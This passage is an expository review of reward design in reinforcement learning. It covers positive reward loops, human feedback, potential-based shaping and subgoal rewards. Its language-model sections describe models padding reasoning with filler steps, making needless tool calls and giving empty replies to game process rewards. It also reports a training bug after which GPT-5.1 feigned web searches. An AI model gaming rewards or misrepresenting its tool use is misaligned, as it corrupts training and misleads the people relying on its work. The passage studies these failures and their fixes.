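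Making the reward positive was not enough on its own, though. The reward eᴰ, which is always between 1 and 2.72, failed on Ant and scored only 0.24 on Walker2d, perhaps because even the worst step earned more than a third of the maximum reward. The learning algorithm also mattered, since the neutral reward did poorly on BipedalWalker with PPO but very well with TD3.

### Recent work on the same bias

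In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search for better reward formulas by combining and modifying existing ones. They trained an agent with each of 200 candidates on a simplified version of Space Invaders. The best formula always gives a reward between 0 and 1. It beat GAIL's usual formula by 12.5% in that game and also did better in two other simplified Atari games.

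Two formulas whose rewards were mostly negative did poorly on these games. The researchers think this was probably because they encouraged agents to end episodes early. The new formula and GAIL's both give positive rewards, so the sign can't explain why the new one did better. A bigger difference is how much they reward bad play. For steps typical of a nearly random agent, GAIL's formula gives about 18% of the reward for a step with D = 0.5, and the new one gives less than 1%. Aimless survival therefore earns almost nothing under the new formula. A loop of expert-like steps would still earn reward, but the games don't test for this because in all of them an episode ends when the player loses.

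For their robot tasks, Chirra and colleagues avoided the problem by making every episode last 1,000 steps. The documentation for the imitation library warns against episodes of variable length under the heading "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". In the games, however, fixing the length made performance significantly worse, so the researchers let those episodes end normally. This may be because, as the documentation explains, ending an episode once the outcome is settled speeds up training by leaving a larger share of steps on which the agent's actions matter.

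### Human trainers give mostly positive reward

People who train an agent by hand can create survival bias without any discriminator. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) looked at how 46 people had trained agents to play Tetris or drive the under-powered car in Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave mostly positive reward.

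Such feedback easily creates positive circuits, the loops with a positive total reward that keep an agent from its goal. Knox and Stone noticed that earlier projects had used unusually low discount factors, often 0.7 to 0.9, and suspected that positive circuits were the reason. To check, they modelled the feedback from each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers and trained new agents on each model at a range of discount factors. With no discounting, the car never reached the top within the 400-step limit under any of the 19 models. At γ = 0.99, the same was true for 18 of them. The agents that failed generally collected more of the predicted human reward than those that succeeded, so they were good at maximising the reward they were given.

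The trainers had originally worked with an agent that considered only immediate reward, and they might have behaved differently with a more far-sighted one. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Volunteers recruited online pressed one key for reward and another for punishment. A model learned to predict their feedback, and the agent used these predictions to plan its moves. Each volunteer trained an agent with one of five discount factors, from 0 to 1.

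Agents reached the goal less often as the discount factor rose. Some trainers adapted by giving more punishment, and at 0.99 and above most gave more negative than positive reward. One trainer at 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. But adapting was difficult, and 35 of the 42 trainers left the agent with at least one positive circuit, a loop of squares that gives net positive reward. These included half of the trainers whose feedback was mostly negative, since a few squares can form such a loop even when the total reward over the session is negative.

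### Sending the agent back to the start

Knox and Stone reject the simplest remedy, making all human feedback negative, because it works only if every ending is a success and it stops the trainer from deciding which endings are good. A low discount factor works, but the trainer then has to approve or disapprove of each move because the agent doesn't plan far enough ahead to find a route itself.

Their alternative was to remove the end of the episode. When the agent reached the goal, it went back to the start and kept collecting reward, which counted toward the same return. Reaching the goal no longer stopped the flow of reward, and adding a constant to every reward no longer changed the best policy. In a second experiment, with 107 trainers, performance was similar at every discount factor below 1. The agents with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, though not by a significant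 margin. Positive circuits can still exist in such a task, but they cause trouble only if going round one yields more reward than repeatedly travelling to the goal.

Agents that planned far ahead also learned more about the task. Knox and Stone started the agents that had learned to reach the goal reliably from each of ten squares that were not on the usual route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten squares. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values.

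This success depended on a small grid in which the agent could recalculate the value of every square many times a second. In larger tasks, an agent usually has to focus on states near its current position. When Knox and Stone imposed that restriction, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250, even though the task no longer had an end. Every value started at zero, so positive feedback made familiar squares look better than unexplored ones, and the agent stayed where it had already been. Positive reward can therefore cause lingering even when reaching the goal does not stop the agent from collecting more reward.

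In their last experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the goal. Removing the episode endings still gave the best results when the agent could plan over the whole grid. When the endings remained, the agent with restricted planning did better than the one with full planning. Knox and Stone suspect that the restricted agent was less able to find the positive circuits, so it wandered into the goal more often.

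### Comparisons and emergency stops

Learning from other kinds of human feedback can also go wrong when episodes have different lengths. Freire and colleagues tested a method that learns a reward from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. On their two tasks in which the agent can stay or leave, every clip had the same length and every step the same reward, so all clips were equally good and the comparisons contained no useful information. The learned reward stayed at its random starting values, and whether the agent stayed or left depended on chance. The implementation did not account for the only difference that mattered between clips, which was whether they led to the end of the episode.

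An emergency stop gives the agent even less information. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studied agents that receive −1 when a supervisor stops them and 0 otherwise. In one test, the supervisor stopped a simulated lander when it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

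Hovering and landing safely both have a return of zero, so the feedback gives the agent no reason to land. The training method may even have slightly favoured hovering, because it also rewards agents for varying their actions. With a fixed list of possible actions, that bonus is never negative, so prolonging the episode can increase its total but not reduce it. Pronovost and colleagues got the lander to complete its task by starting from an imperfect policy that contained some information about landing, and penalising the agent for departing from it.

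## Language models rewarded for each reasoning step or turn

The same definitions apply when developers train language models with reinforcement learning. The agent is the model, and the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. An action can be a single token (a word or part of one), a reasoning step of a sentence or two, or a call to a tool such as a search engine. An episode is one attempt at the question, and it ends when the model produces an end-of-text token, gives its final answer in an agreed format, or reaches a length limit, which works like a time limit.

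A language model can prolong an episode more easily than an agent controlling a bicycle or a walking robot can, because it chooses at every token whether to stop and doesn't have to keep its balance to continue. It also partly controls what counts as a step, since software often uses an answer's formatting to divide it into steps.

The simplest reward for a maths question is a terminal reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the model receives a single number for an answer that may run to thousands of tokens. A process reward adds a score for each reasoning step, usually from a process reward model, a second network that estimates whether each step is correct. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) produced the training labels for such a network automatically. They had a language model complete each partial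 solution eight times, and labelled its last step correct if any attempt reached the right answer.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that training with process rewards could match the accuracy of training on final answers alone in about 30% as many updates. This result depended on not adding the step scores together.

### How a long wrong answer outscores a short right one

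Gao and colleagues' process reward model scored each step between 0 and 1, so no step could lower the return. The return was the undiscounted sum of these scores, plus 5 for a correct final answer.

One example is a question about the tenth term of a number sequence. The first five steps of the model's solution scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, a total of 4.78. If the model had stopped there with the right answer, its return would have been 9.78. Instead it added steps consisting of a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji. These each scored between 0.12 and 0.20.

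The process reward model clearly did not rate the filler as good reasoning, but those low scores are still above zero. At 0.15 a step, 34 filler steps earn 5.1, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. A model that fills the available space and never answers can therefore outscore one that solves the problem in five steps. The example solution's return of 146.42 must have taken more than 140 steps, since no step can earn more than 1.

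The damage showed up quickly. Gao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with several rewards and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers plus process reward | 11.2% |
| The same, with process reward capped (Clip) | 30.3% |
| The same, with differences between steps (Delta) | 30.7% |
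| The same, with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2% is the accuracy after the first of five passes through the training data, and accuracy fell after that. Answers grew much longer over the same period, both in tokens and in steps. This controlled comparison, together with the examples of filler, is about as clear a demonstration of the problem as any in the literature.

### Capping step rewards and using differences

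Gao and colleagues' first fix, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, all five good steps in the sequence problem would earn 0 and a filler step with a score of 0.15 would earn −0.75, so padding would lower the return. Repeating a step that scores above the threshold doesn't change the return.

Their other repair, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last one gets nothing because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. The five steps above would earn 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0, which add up to 0.98, the score of the first step. Extra steps don't change that total, because every score after the first is added once and subtracted once.

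The researchers also tested the rewards on solutions that they had padded by hand with nonsense steps, a repeated middle step or a repeated last sentence. Clip and Delta limited the return in the tests with nonsense and repeated steps. Under the more familiar remedies of penalizing length or dividing the reward by the number of steps, a padded solution could still score higher than the original. Averaging fails because repeating a high-scoring sentence raises the average.

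The repaired process reward added little in these experiments. When each of the six models gave its single most likely answer, training with Clip and Delta changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points compared with rewarding correct answers alone. The gains were somewhat larger when the models sampled their answers at random. So the repairs removed the harm, but most of the improvement over the untrained models came from the reward for correct answers.

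### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues blame the summation of step scores. Training with summed scores collapsed after about 25 updates, even though their process reward model could give negative scores to wrong steps. By update 80, the language model's average score over five maths benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training.

In one nine-step answer from the training run, the first three steps planned the work and scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The next six attempted the solution, and because some contained errors, their scores added up to −0.17. The whole answer therefore earned 2.54, while stopping after the plan would have earned 2.71, and more planning would have earned more still. The model learned to write only planning steps, where the reward was safe, and never attempt a solution, much as the fibre tracers learned to keep away from the edge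 of the white matter.

The alternative is to score an answer by its worst step. In the example, that score is −0.70, from a step in the middle of the solution. Padding the answer with planning cannot raise the score, because an extra step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. With this change, training remained stable for more than 200 updates and the same model reached an average of 49.3%.

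The model then failed in the opposite direction. Around update 270, it began to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave a harmless greeting a high score even though nothing followed. An answer with almost no steps also had few places to lose reward. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used process rewards alone. In another variant, a badly chosen baseline penalised answers for having more steps, so the model put an enormous amount of text into a single step.

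Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the training problems prevented the empty replies. Average accuracy across the five benchmarks rose to 53.3%, but nearly all of the gain came from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The average on the other four rose from 45.4% to 46.0%.

Even checking the final answer did not always stop repetition. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards, a few long, highly repetitive answers happened to end correctly, so they earned the full reward. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving such answers no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

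### Cliff: reward up to the first mistake

*CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a teacher model mark the first mistake in each wrong answer instead of scoring every step. Everything before the mistake counts as sound reasoning, and everything from that point on counts as wrong. This is meant to treat an attempt that goes wrong only on its last line better than one that starts with a mistake.

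The method builds on GRPO, a common training algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is positive if it did better than the group average and negative if it did worse, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. If half the answers are correct, tokens in correct answers have an advantage of 1 and tokens in wrong answers −1. Cliff changes this to:

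- tokens in a correct answer: A − b
- tokens before the first mistake in a wrong answer: λA − b
- tokens from the first mistake onwards: the usual negative advantage, minus b

Here A is the advantage of a correct answer, b is a small correction that makes the average over all tokens zero, and λ (lambda) sets how much credit sound reasoning gets when the answer is wrong.

A large λ brings back the incentive to write longer answers, because a model could earn credit by writing more correct sentences before it goes wrong. The researchers give two conditions that together rule out this length hacking. A correct answer must always have a higher total advantage than a wrong one, and a wrong answer must not be able to raise its total by lengthening the correct part.

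Suppose A is 1 and b is 0.05, which is close to the value the researchers observed. A correct answer of 1,200 tokens then has a total of 1,140. If λ is 0.5, each sound token in a wrong answer adds 0.45, so 3,000 of them add 1,350 and the wrong answer can get a higher total than the correct one. Keeping λ below the average length of a correct answer divided by the maximum length, about 0.3 in their training, prevents this. But at λ = 0.2, each sound token still adds 0.15, so a wrong answer gains from being longer. To remove that gain, λ must be no more than b/A, which is 0.05 here. The main experiments therefore set λ to 0, so each extra sound token in a wrong answer lowers its total by 0.05.

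The analysis covers only groups in which b is positive, meaning that the overall pressure in the group is towards longer answers. Cliff also needs a separate rule that treats the whole of any answer that hits the length limit as wrong, because a teacher might find no mistake in an answer that never finishes.

Han and colleagues add that the condition on lengthening is stricter than sound training requires. The method is meant to reward extra tokens when they are genuine reasoning that takes the model further before it errs. Lengthening is hacking only if the extra tokens are padding or repetition, and the teacher must distinguish these from reasoning.

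That is a fair point, but under its instructions the teacher must treat repetition and gibberish as mistakes and never flag a step that is merely unnecessary or verbose. A string of true but useless statements would therefore count as sound. This hardly matters when λ is 0, but at higher values the teacher would offer little protection against such statements.

The researchers tried three values of λ on a model with 4 billion parameters:

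| Training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correct answers only | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 64.0% | 1,959 |

At λ = 1, answers were 30% longer than at λ = 0 and slightly less accurate, as the theory predicts. But λ = 0.5 did not lengthen answers, even though it is well outside both safe ranges. So while meeting the conditions rules out length hacking, violating them evidently doesn't always cause it. Han and colleagues attribute the longer answers at λ = 1 to hacking but don't report how much of the added text was padding. Those answers were still more accurate than the ones from plain GRPO.

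### Why longer answers are not proof of padding

Answers often get longer when the only reward is for a correct result. In Han and colleagues' experiments, plain GRPO lengthened them too. Their analysis explains when this should happen. Leaving aside answers cut off by the length limit, the net pressure towards longer answers in a group is

number of answers × σ × (average length of correct answers − average length of wrong answers)

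where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If correct answers average 1,500 tokens and wrong ones 1,200, training pushes length up. If the averages are the other way round, it pushes length down. A model that solves more problems when it checks its work will therefore learn to write more, with no reward for any individual step.

A second cause is that some versions of GRPO divide each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets, so the model can reduce the penalty per token by making its wrong answers longer. This side effect of the algorithm can occur even if every reward is terminal.

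Length alone is not enough to identify padding. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the process reward rose while accuracy fell, and the added steps were visibly empty. In Cheng and colleagues' late failure, the process reward also rose while accuracy fell, but the answers had become shorter.

### Rewards for length and partial credit

A designer can also reward length directly. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer questions about charts and explain their reasoning. One of several rewards was 1 if the answer was between 150 and 400 tokens long and 0 otherwise, because longer explanations usually help up to a point. Some models padded their answers with newline characters or repeated the same step. This tended to happen early in training, and a model that started doing it might not recover.

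The reward was capped at 1, so the models had no reason to pad beyond 150 tokens, but the cap did not ensure that those tokens contained any reasoning. Sinha and colleagues made the reward gradual, with half of it given at 100 tokens, and gave no reward to an answer with more than five newlines in a row. They describe the failure and the fix but measure neither, and the newline rule still allows other kinds of filler.

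*LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests more carefully whether a wrong answer should earn anything for good intermediate work. Models were trained on questions that require eight linked facts from about 128,000 tokens of documents. A correct answer earned 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for naming the people, places and events along the chain of facts. A wrong answer earned nothing in the standard version, but in a second version it could still earn up to 0.3 for naming them.

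The model averaged 59.0% over five benchmarks when only correct answers could earn the extra credit, and 57.1% when wrong ones could too. It scored 53.3% before training, and 53.7% after training with no credit for the intermediate names. Giving wrong answers partial credit therefore lowered the score by about two points, but was still better than giving no credit for the names. The harm may have been modest because this partial credit, unlike the summed scores in Gao and colleagues' experiment, could never raise a wrong answer's reward above a right one's.

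Lin and colleagues believe that credit for wrong answers taught the model to list names from the documents instead of reasoning about them. Their curves don't fit this well, because a model that was listing names should have mentioned more of the relevant ones, and this model scored lower for naming them than the standard version. Its combined reward was higher, but partly because that reward also counted wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that the extra credit made correct answers a smaller part of the reward that training maximized.

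The model still wrote at length even though only correct answers earned the credit. Around the 120th round of training, many responses reached the 32,000-token limit before giving a final answer, so they earned nothing. Responses then became shorter for a while before growing again. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also scores individual steps only when the final answer is right, and adds a penalty for repeated phrases to prevent loops.

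### Tool calls and turns

When a model works with tools, each call adds a turn to the episode. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, reports that models make many redundant calls if each successful call earns a reward. Similarly, if a model delegates work to copies of itself and its reward grows with the number working in parallel, it can start copies that do nothing useful. According to the survey, the developers of Kimi K2.5 countered this by adding a "finish" reward and reducing both it and the reward for parallel work to zero over the course of training.

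A cap on per-turn rewards limits the gain from extra tool calls but doesn't remove it. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), success earns 1, failure earns −1, and each turn with a valid tool call adds 0.1, with these bonuses capped at a total of 1. A failure with ten valid calls earns 0, less than any success. But a model that succeeds in two calls earns 1.2, and it could earn 2 by making eight more calls that it doesn't need.

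Such rewards do not always lead to padding. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) rewarded a model for splitting its reasoning into parallel branches, and found no clear evidence that the model added redundant branches. The paper credits a small and capped reward, a limit of 40,000 tokens, and earlier training on good examples, but did not test their effects separately.

Needless tool calls can also build up when a reward doesn't penalize them, even if it doesn't reward each call. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer chemistry questions with a pool of 137 tools. Questions needed 3.15 calls on average. One of their rewards depended on how many of the right tools a model called, with no deduction for wrong ones, so a model could score well by calling every tool. They list excessive tool calls and episodes that never reach an answer among the failures caused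 by different reward designs.

To discourage unnecessary calls, Dariani and colleagues also used a reward based on the F1 score, which falls when a model makes them. A model that uses all three tools it needs and nine others has an F1 score of only 0.4. Excessive calling resembles padding, but its cause is slightly different, because without the F1 penalty a needless call neither raises nor lowers the reward.

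A judge that rewards good working habits can also let an agent earn reward by adding unnecessary steps. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose reward depends partly on repeated attempts to fix a problem and test it again. The agent can earn that part of the reward by running the same test several times. The paper adds automatic checks that give −1 for behaviour like this and 0 otherwise, so no call can earn a positive reward from the checks.

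According to an OpenAI passage quoted by a forum user, Jayjader, a training bug rewarded GPT-5.1 for superficial use of its web tool. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, and this made up most of its deceptive behaviour after release. OpenAI does not say in the passage whether the model's episodes became longer, so the case is evidence only that models learn to make tool calls that earn reward.

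Some developers have stopped rewarding individual turns and calls. *MUA-RL* (2025) gives an agent a reward of 1 for completing the user's task and 0 otherwise, so correct tool syntax alone receives no reward. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) measures how much time a team of models saves by working in parallel, but does not include that measurement in the reward.

Rewarding only the final answer removes the gain from needless tool calls but does not discourage them. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that an agent rewarded this way can search the web for help with simple arithmetic and lose nothing, provided its answer is right. The paper's remedy is to have a second model judge whether each call was necessary and to deduct reward for those that were not. Necessary calls earn no bonus, because a bonus would give the agent a reason to make more of them.

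## Paying for the outcome or for net progress

If only the final answer earns reward, an agent gains nothing from needless tool calls, and the same change works in any task where ordinary steps earn reward. A designer can also keep per-step rewards but base them on net progress, so that an agent that undoes its progress loses the reward it earned for it.

### A reward only at the end

If an agent receives only a positive reward B for completing the task, waiting earns c = 0 per step. The break-even bonus c/(1 − γ) is then also zero, so with discounting any B makes finishing better than waiting. At γ = 0.99, a success worth 1 now is worth 0.90 after ten steps of delay and 0.37 after a hundred.

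Without discounting, the agent, like the maze robot, neither gains nor loses by delaying. A terminal reward that falls with each step can give it a reason to finish sooner. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds that uses this kind of reward. An agent that reaches the goal receives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken/324), which is 0.94 after 20 steps and 0.17 after 300.

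When rewards are discounted, a negative terminal reward, such as the −1 for letting a balanced pole fall, still favours delay. An agent that receives −1 for losing at chess would likewise do best to stall in a hopeless position.

### The price of sparse feedback

An agent that has never succeeded has no returns to learn from, so it can only explore. For example, a corridor might have one action that moves the agent a square forward and another that sends it back to the start. An agent choosing between them at random needs 2,046 steps on average to get through ten squares, and about 2.1 million to get through twenty.

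Earlier researchers had concluded that the number of steps an agent needs to learn to reach a goal without prior knowledge grows at least exponentially with the size of the problem, unless the learning method has extra help. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that the problem becomes tractable with a small change, either penalising every action or changing the agent's initial values.

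The difficulty can appear suddenly as a task grows. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with a reward only at the goal. After 3,000 episodes, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time on a 5×5 grid and 2.3% of the time on an 8×8 grid. Adding rewards that a language model wrote and revised after short trial runs raised success on the larger grid to 97.6%. But in a small room with lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time without extra rewards and 54% with them, although results varied too much between runs to show a clear difference.

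Sparse feedback also makes it hard to tell which steps mattered. Without discounting, every action in a successful episode has the same return, including the wrong turns. With γ = 0.99, a wrong turn that wastes two steps lowers the return by only 2%. If the agent succeeds half the time, its average return falls from about 0.50 to 0.49, leaving aside the discount on the rest of the route. A learner that compared averages would need roughly 20,000 episodes with the wrong turn and as many without it to distinguish that difference from chance.

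### When a mixture brings the problem back

Designers often respond by keeping the terminal reward and adding smaller rewards along the way. Rearranging the break-even formula shows that a reward on every step is safe for an agent that is ready to finish only if it is less than B(1 − γ), which is 0.01 when B is 1 and γ is 0.99. Without discounting, any positive reward per step is too large. TractOracle's bonus for a plausible path was below break-even if well-aligned steps could continue, and the summed process rewards for language models had no discounting.

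Occasional rewards can have the same effect. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) include an example of a football robot rewarded for scoring and for getting the ball, in which the rewards for touches can add up to more than the reward for a goal. If a goal earns 10 and ends the episode, while a touch earns 1 and is available every ten steps, touching the ball forever has a discounted return of 10.5 at γ = 0.99. The slides suggest balancing the sizes of the two rewards but describe this as tricky in practice.

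A reward that the agent can collect only once gives it less reason to prolong an episode. Suppose an agent at the exit can earn 1 by leaving, or first fetch a one-time bonus of 0.2 and then return. At γ = 0.99, the detour is worthwhile only if the round trip takes fewer than about 20 steps. Wang and colleagues point out that one-time bonuses can still change which route is best, but they do not accumulate. Rewarding the highest risk score in the factory-robot tests similarly worked because repeating a near miss added no reward.

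### Charging for steps backwards

The bicycle that rode in circles earned reward for approaching its goal and paid nothing for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without creating such loops. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives an extra reward of

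F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Without discounting, F is simply the change in potential. For a loop that starts at s₀, passes through s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₘ₋₁, and returns to s₀, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(sₘ₋₁)] = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is zero whatever the potentials are.

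For example, suppose squares A, B, C and D form a ring, and their distances from the goal are 3, 2, 1 and 2. The table compares a reward of 1 for each step closer with shaping that uses the negative of the distance as the potential, both without discounting.

| Step | Reward for approaching | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | −2 − (−3) = 1 |
| B to C | 1 | −1 − (−2) = 1 |
| C to D | 0 | −2 − (−1) = −1 |
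| D to A | 0 | −3 − (−2) = −1 |
| Whole lap | 2 | 0 |

With discounting, a lap earns slightly more than zero. At γ = 0.99, the discounted shaping rewards for one lap from A total 0.12, and circling forever earns 3. But going straight to the goal also earns exactly 3 in shaping rewards, so the agent gains nothing by circling. If reaching the goal earns a further 10, going straight there returns 12.8 and circling returns 3. With the simple reward for approaching, going straight there would also return 12.8, but circling would return 50.5.

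*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, points out that with discounting, the guarantee is only that no policy can raise its return by looping, not that a loop earns no shaping reward, as people sometimes say.

### What the theorem guarantees

For an episode that ends in state s_N after N steps, the same cancellation gives

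shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀) + γᴺΦ(s_N)

The agent cannot affect the potential of the starting state, so if the potential at the end is zero, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with shaping exactly when it is optimal without it. They also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer can rule this out only by knowing more about how the environment works.

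The theorem assumes that the environment stays the same and that the potential depends only on the state. It also requires either a discount factor below 1 or an absorbing state that every policy is certain to reach eventually (Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides). The second option rules out endless loops by assumption.

The potential does not have to be accurate, because even a wrong one preserves the best policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to let an AI model supply the potentials. The designer can also revise the potential during training. Bahrpeyma adds the condition that each step must use the old state's potential as it was when the agent left that state, and the new state's potential as it was when the agent arrived there.

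However, the theorem also means that adding a potential preserves any incentive to delay already in the original reward. If the fibre tracer is still rewarded for every aligned step, adding a potential would not stop it looping. The designer would have to remove that reward and put the guidance into the potential instead.

A good potential helps because it gives the agent a better starting point. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one that has no shaping but takes its initial value estimates from the potential. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, which designers rarely know but can estimate. Klassen describes a grid from the original experiments where each step gives a reward of −1 and moves go in the chosen direction about 80% of the time. The potential was minus the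 distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total reward the agent can expect on the way there.

### A potential of zero at every ending

The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, or the agent may choose an ending for its potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings, each one step away from a state with a potential of zero:

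| Ending | Original reward | Potential | Shaped reward at γ = 0.99 | Shaped reward with a final potential of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 990 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109.9 | 100 |

The second ending is better, but with these potentials the agent gets a higher return from the first at any discount factor above about 0.1. Setting both final potentials to zero makes the second ending the agent's best choice again. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the final shaping reward to zero instead, but this fails because the return then still includes the potential of the state just before the end.

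Grześ also applies the rule to time limits, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the ordinary potential when time ran out. Both can be right, depending on whether the time limit is treated as a termination or a truncation. The potential must be zero at the time limit if the return stops there. If the algorithm instead bootstraps past the limit, the ordinary potential is correct, because the estimated value of the last state already accounts for that state's potential.

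When the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the rule has the side effect of rewarding the agent for any ending, even a failure. The potential is negative until the episode ends, when it rises to zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar scaled the potential to be −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal, falling into lava then earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned only 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so falling into lava is never the best policy, but an agent early in training has not yet learned what it loses by dying.

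The results fit this explanation. With a 7×7 view of the grid, agents without shaping died in 22.5% of episodes during the first 500,000 training steps, compared with 53.3% for agents whose shaping potential used the straight-line distance.

### The same distance signal with and without cancellation

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also directly compared shaping with a reward for approaching. Their agents had to cross a 9×9 grid divided by a wall or a line of lava with a single opening, and could see only a small area around them. Each figure in the table is the success rate at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

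| Reward in addition to the goal | Wall, 7×7 view | Lava, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view | Lava, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 96% | 71% |
| For approaching, straight-line distance | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Shaping, straight-line distance | 97% | 61% | 93% | 71% |
| Shaping, shortest open path | 98% | 93% | 68% | 89% |

None of the 20 runs with a reward for approaching learned the task, and nearly all their test episodes contained loops. This happened because moving back and forth between two squares, which takes six actions including turns, has a discounted return of about 2.0 at γ = 0.99. Reaching the goal directly has about the same return but is much harder to learn. Shaping with the same distances removed the problem, which is strong evidence that the runs failed because moving away was not penalized.

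Shaping did not always speed up learning. The straight-line potential brought no clear improvement, but the shortest-path potential helped on the lava task. Agents without shaping usually crossed the lava, and most of those that failed ran out of time before they found the opening.

Three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential, a wall and a 5×5 view got stuck in loops and never learned the task, although all ten runs without shaping learned it. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time earned an undiscounted reward of 2.5 to 2.8, while reaching the goal earned about 2.1. Running out of time can earn more because discounting leaves a small positive shaping reward on every step spent far from the goal. Finishing still gives the higher discounted return, but the training software rescaled the rewards and the algorithm estimated their effects over shorter periods.

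To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential by 1 everywhere except at endings, so that standing still brought a small penalty. Two of ten runs still got stuck, so the small positive reward cannot be the whole cause. The theorem concerns the best policy, which an agent may never find in training.

### Subgoals and the confusion of means with ends

Rewarding a subgoal is another common way to guide an agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how a small reward for a subgoal can produce the worst possible behaviour. In its example, an agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a probability ε of reaching a subgoal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the real goal, which gives a reward of M and leads back to the common state. The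 task never ends, so the measure is the average reward per step.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. If the designer changes the reward at the subgoal from −1 to 5, one twentieth of M, a full round earns 1.03 per step, but staying at the subgoal earns 5 per step. The agent then does best by staying there forever, which gives it a true average reward of −1, the lowest possible.

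If the common state earns nothing, the exact condition for staying is that the subgoal's reward is positive and greater than

εM/(1 + ε)

Here the threshold for the subgoal reward is 0.99, just under 1% of the reward for the real goal. This is another form of the break-even calculation. Leaving the subgoal earns M but takes the agent away for an average of 101 steps, so M has to exceed 101 times the reward for staying. If ε were 0.1, the agent could return much sooner, so the threshold would rise to about 9.1 and a subgoal reward of 5 would do no harm.

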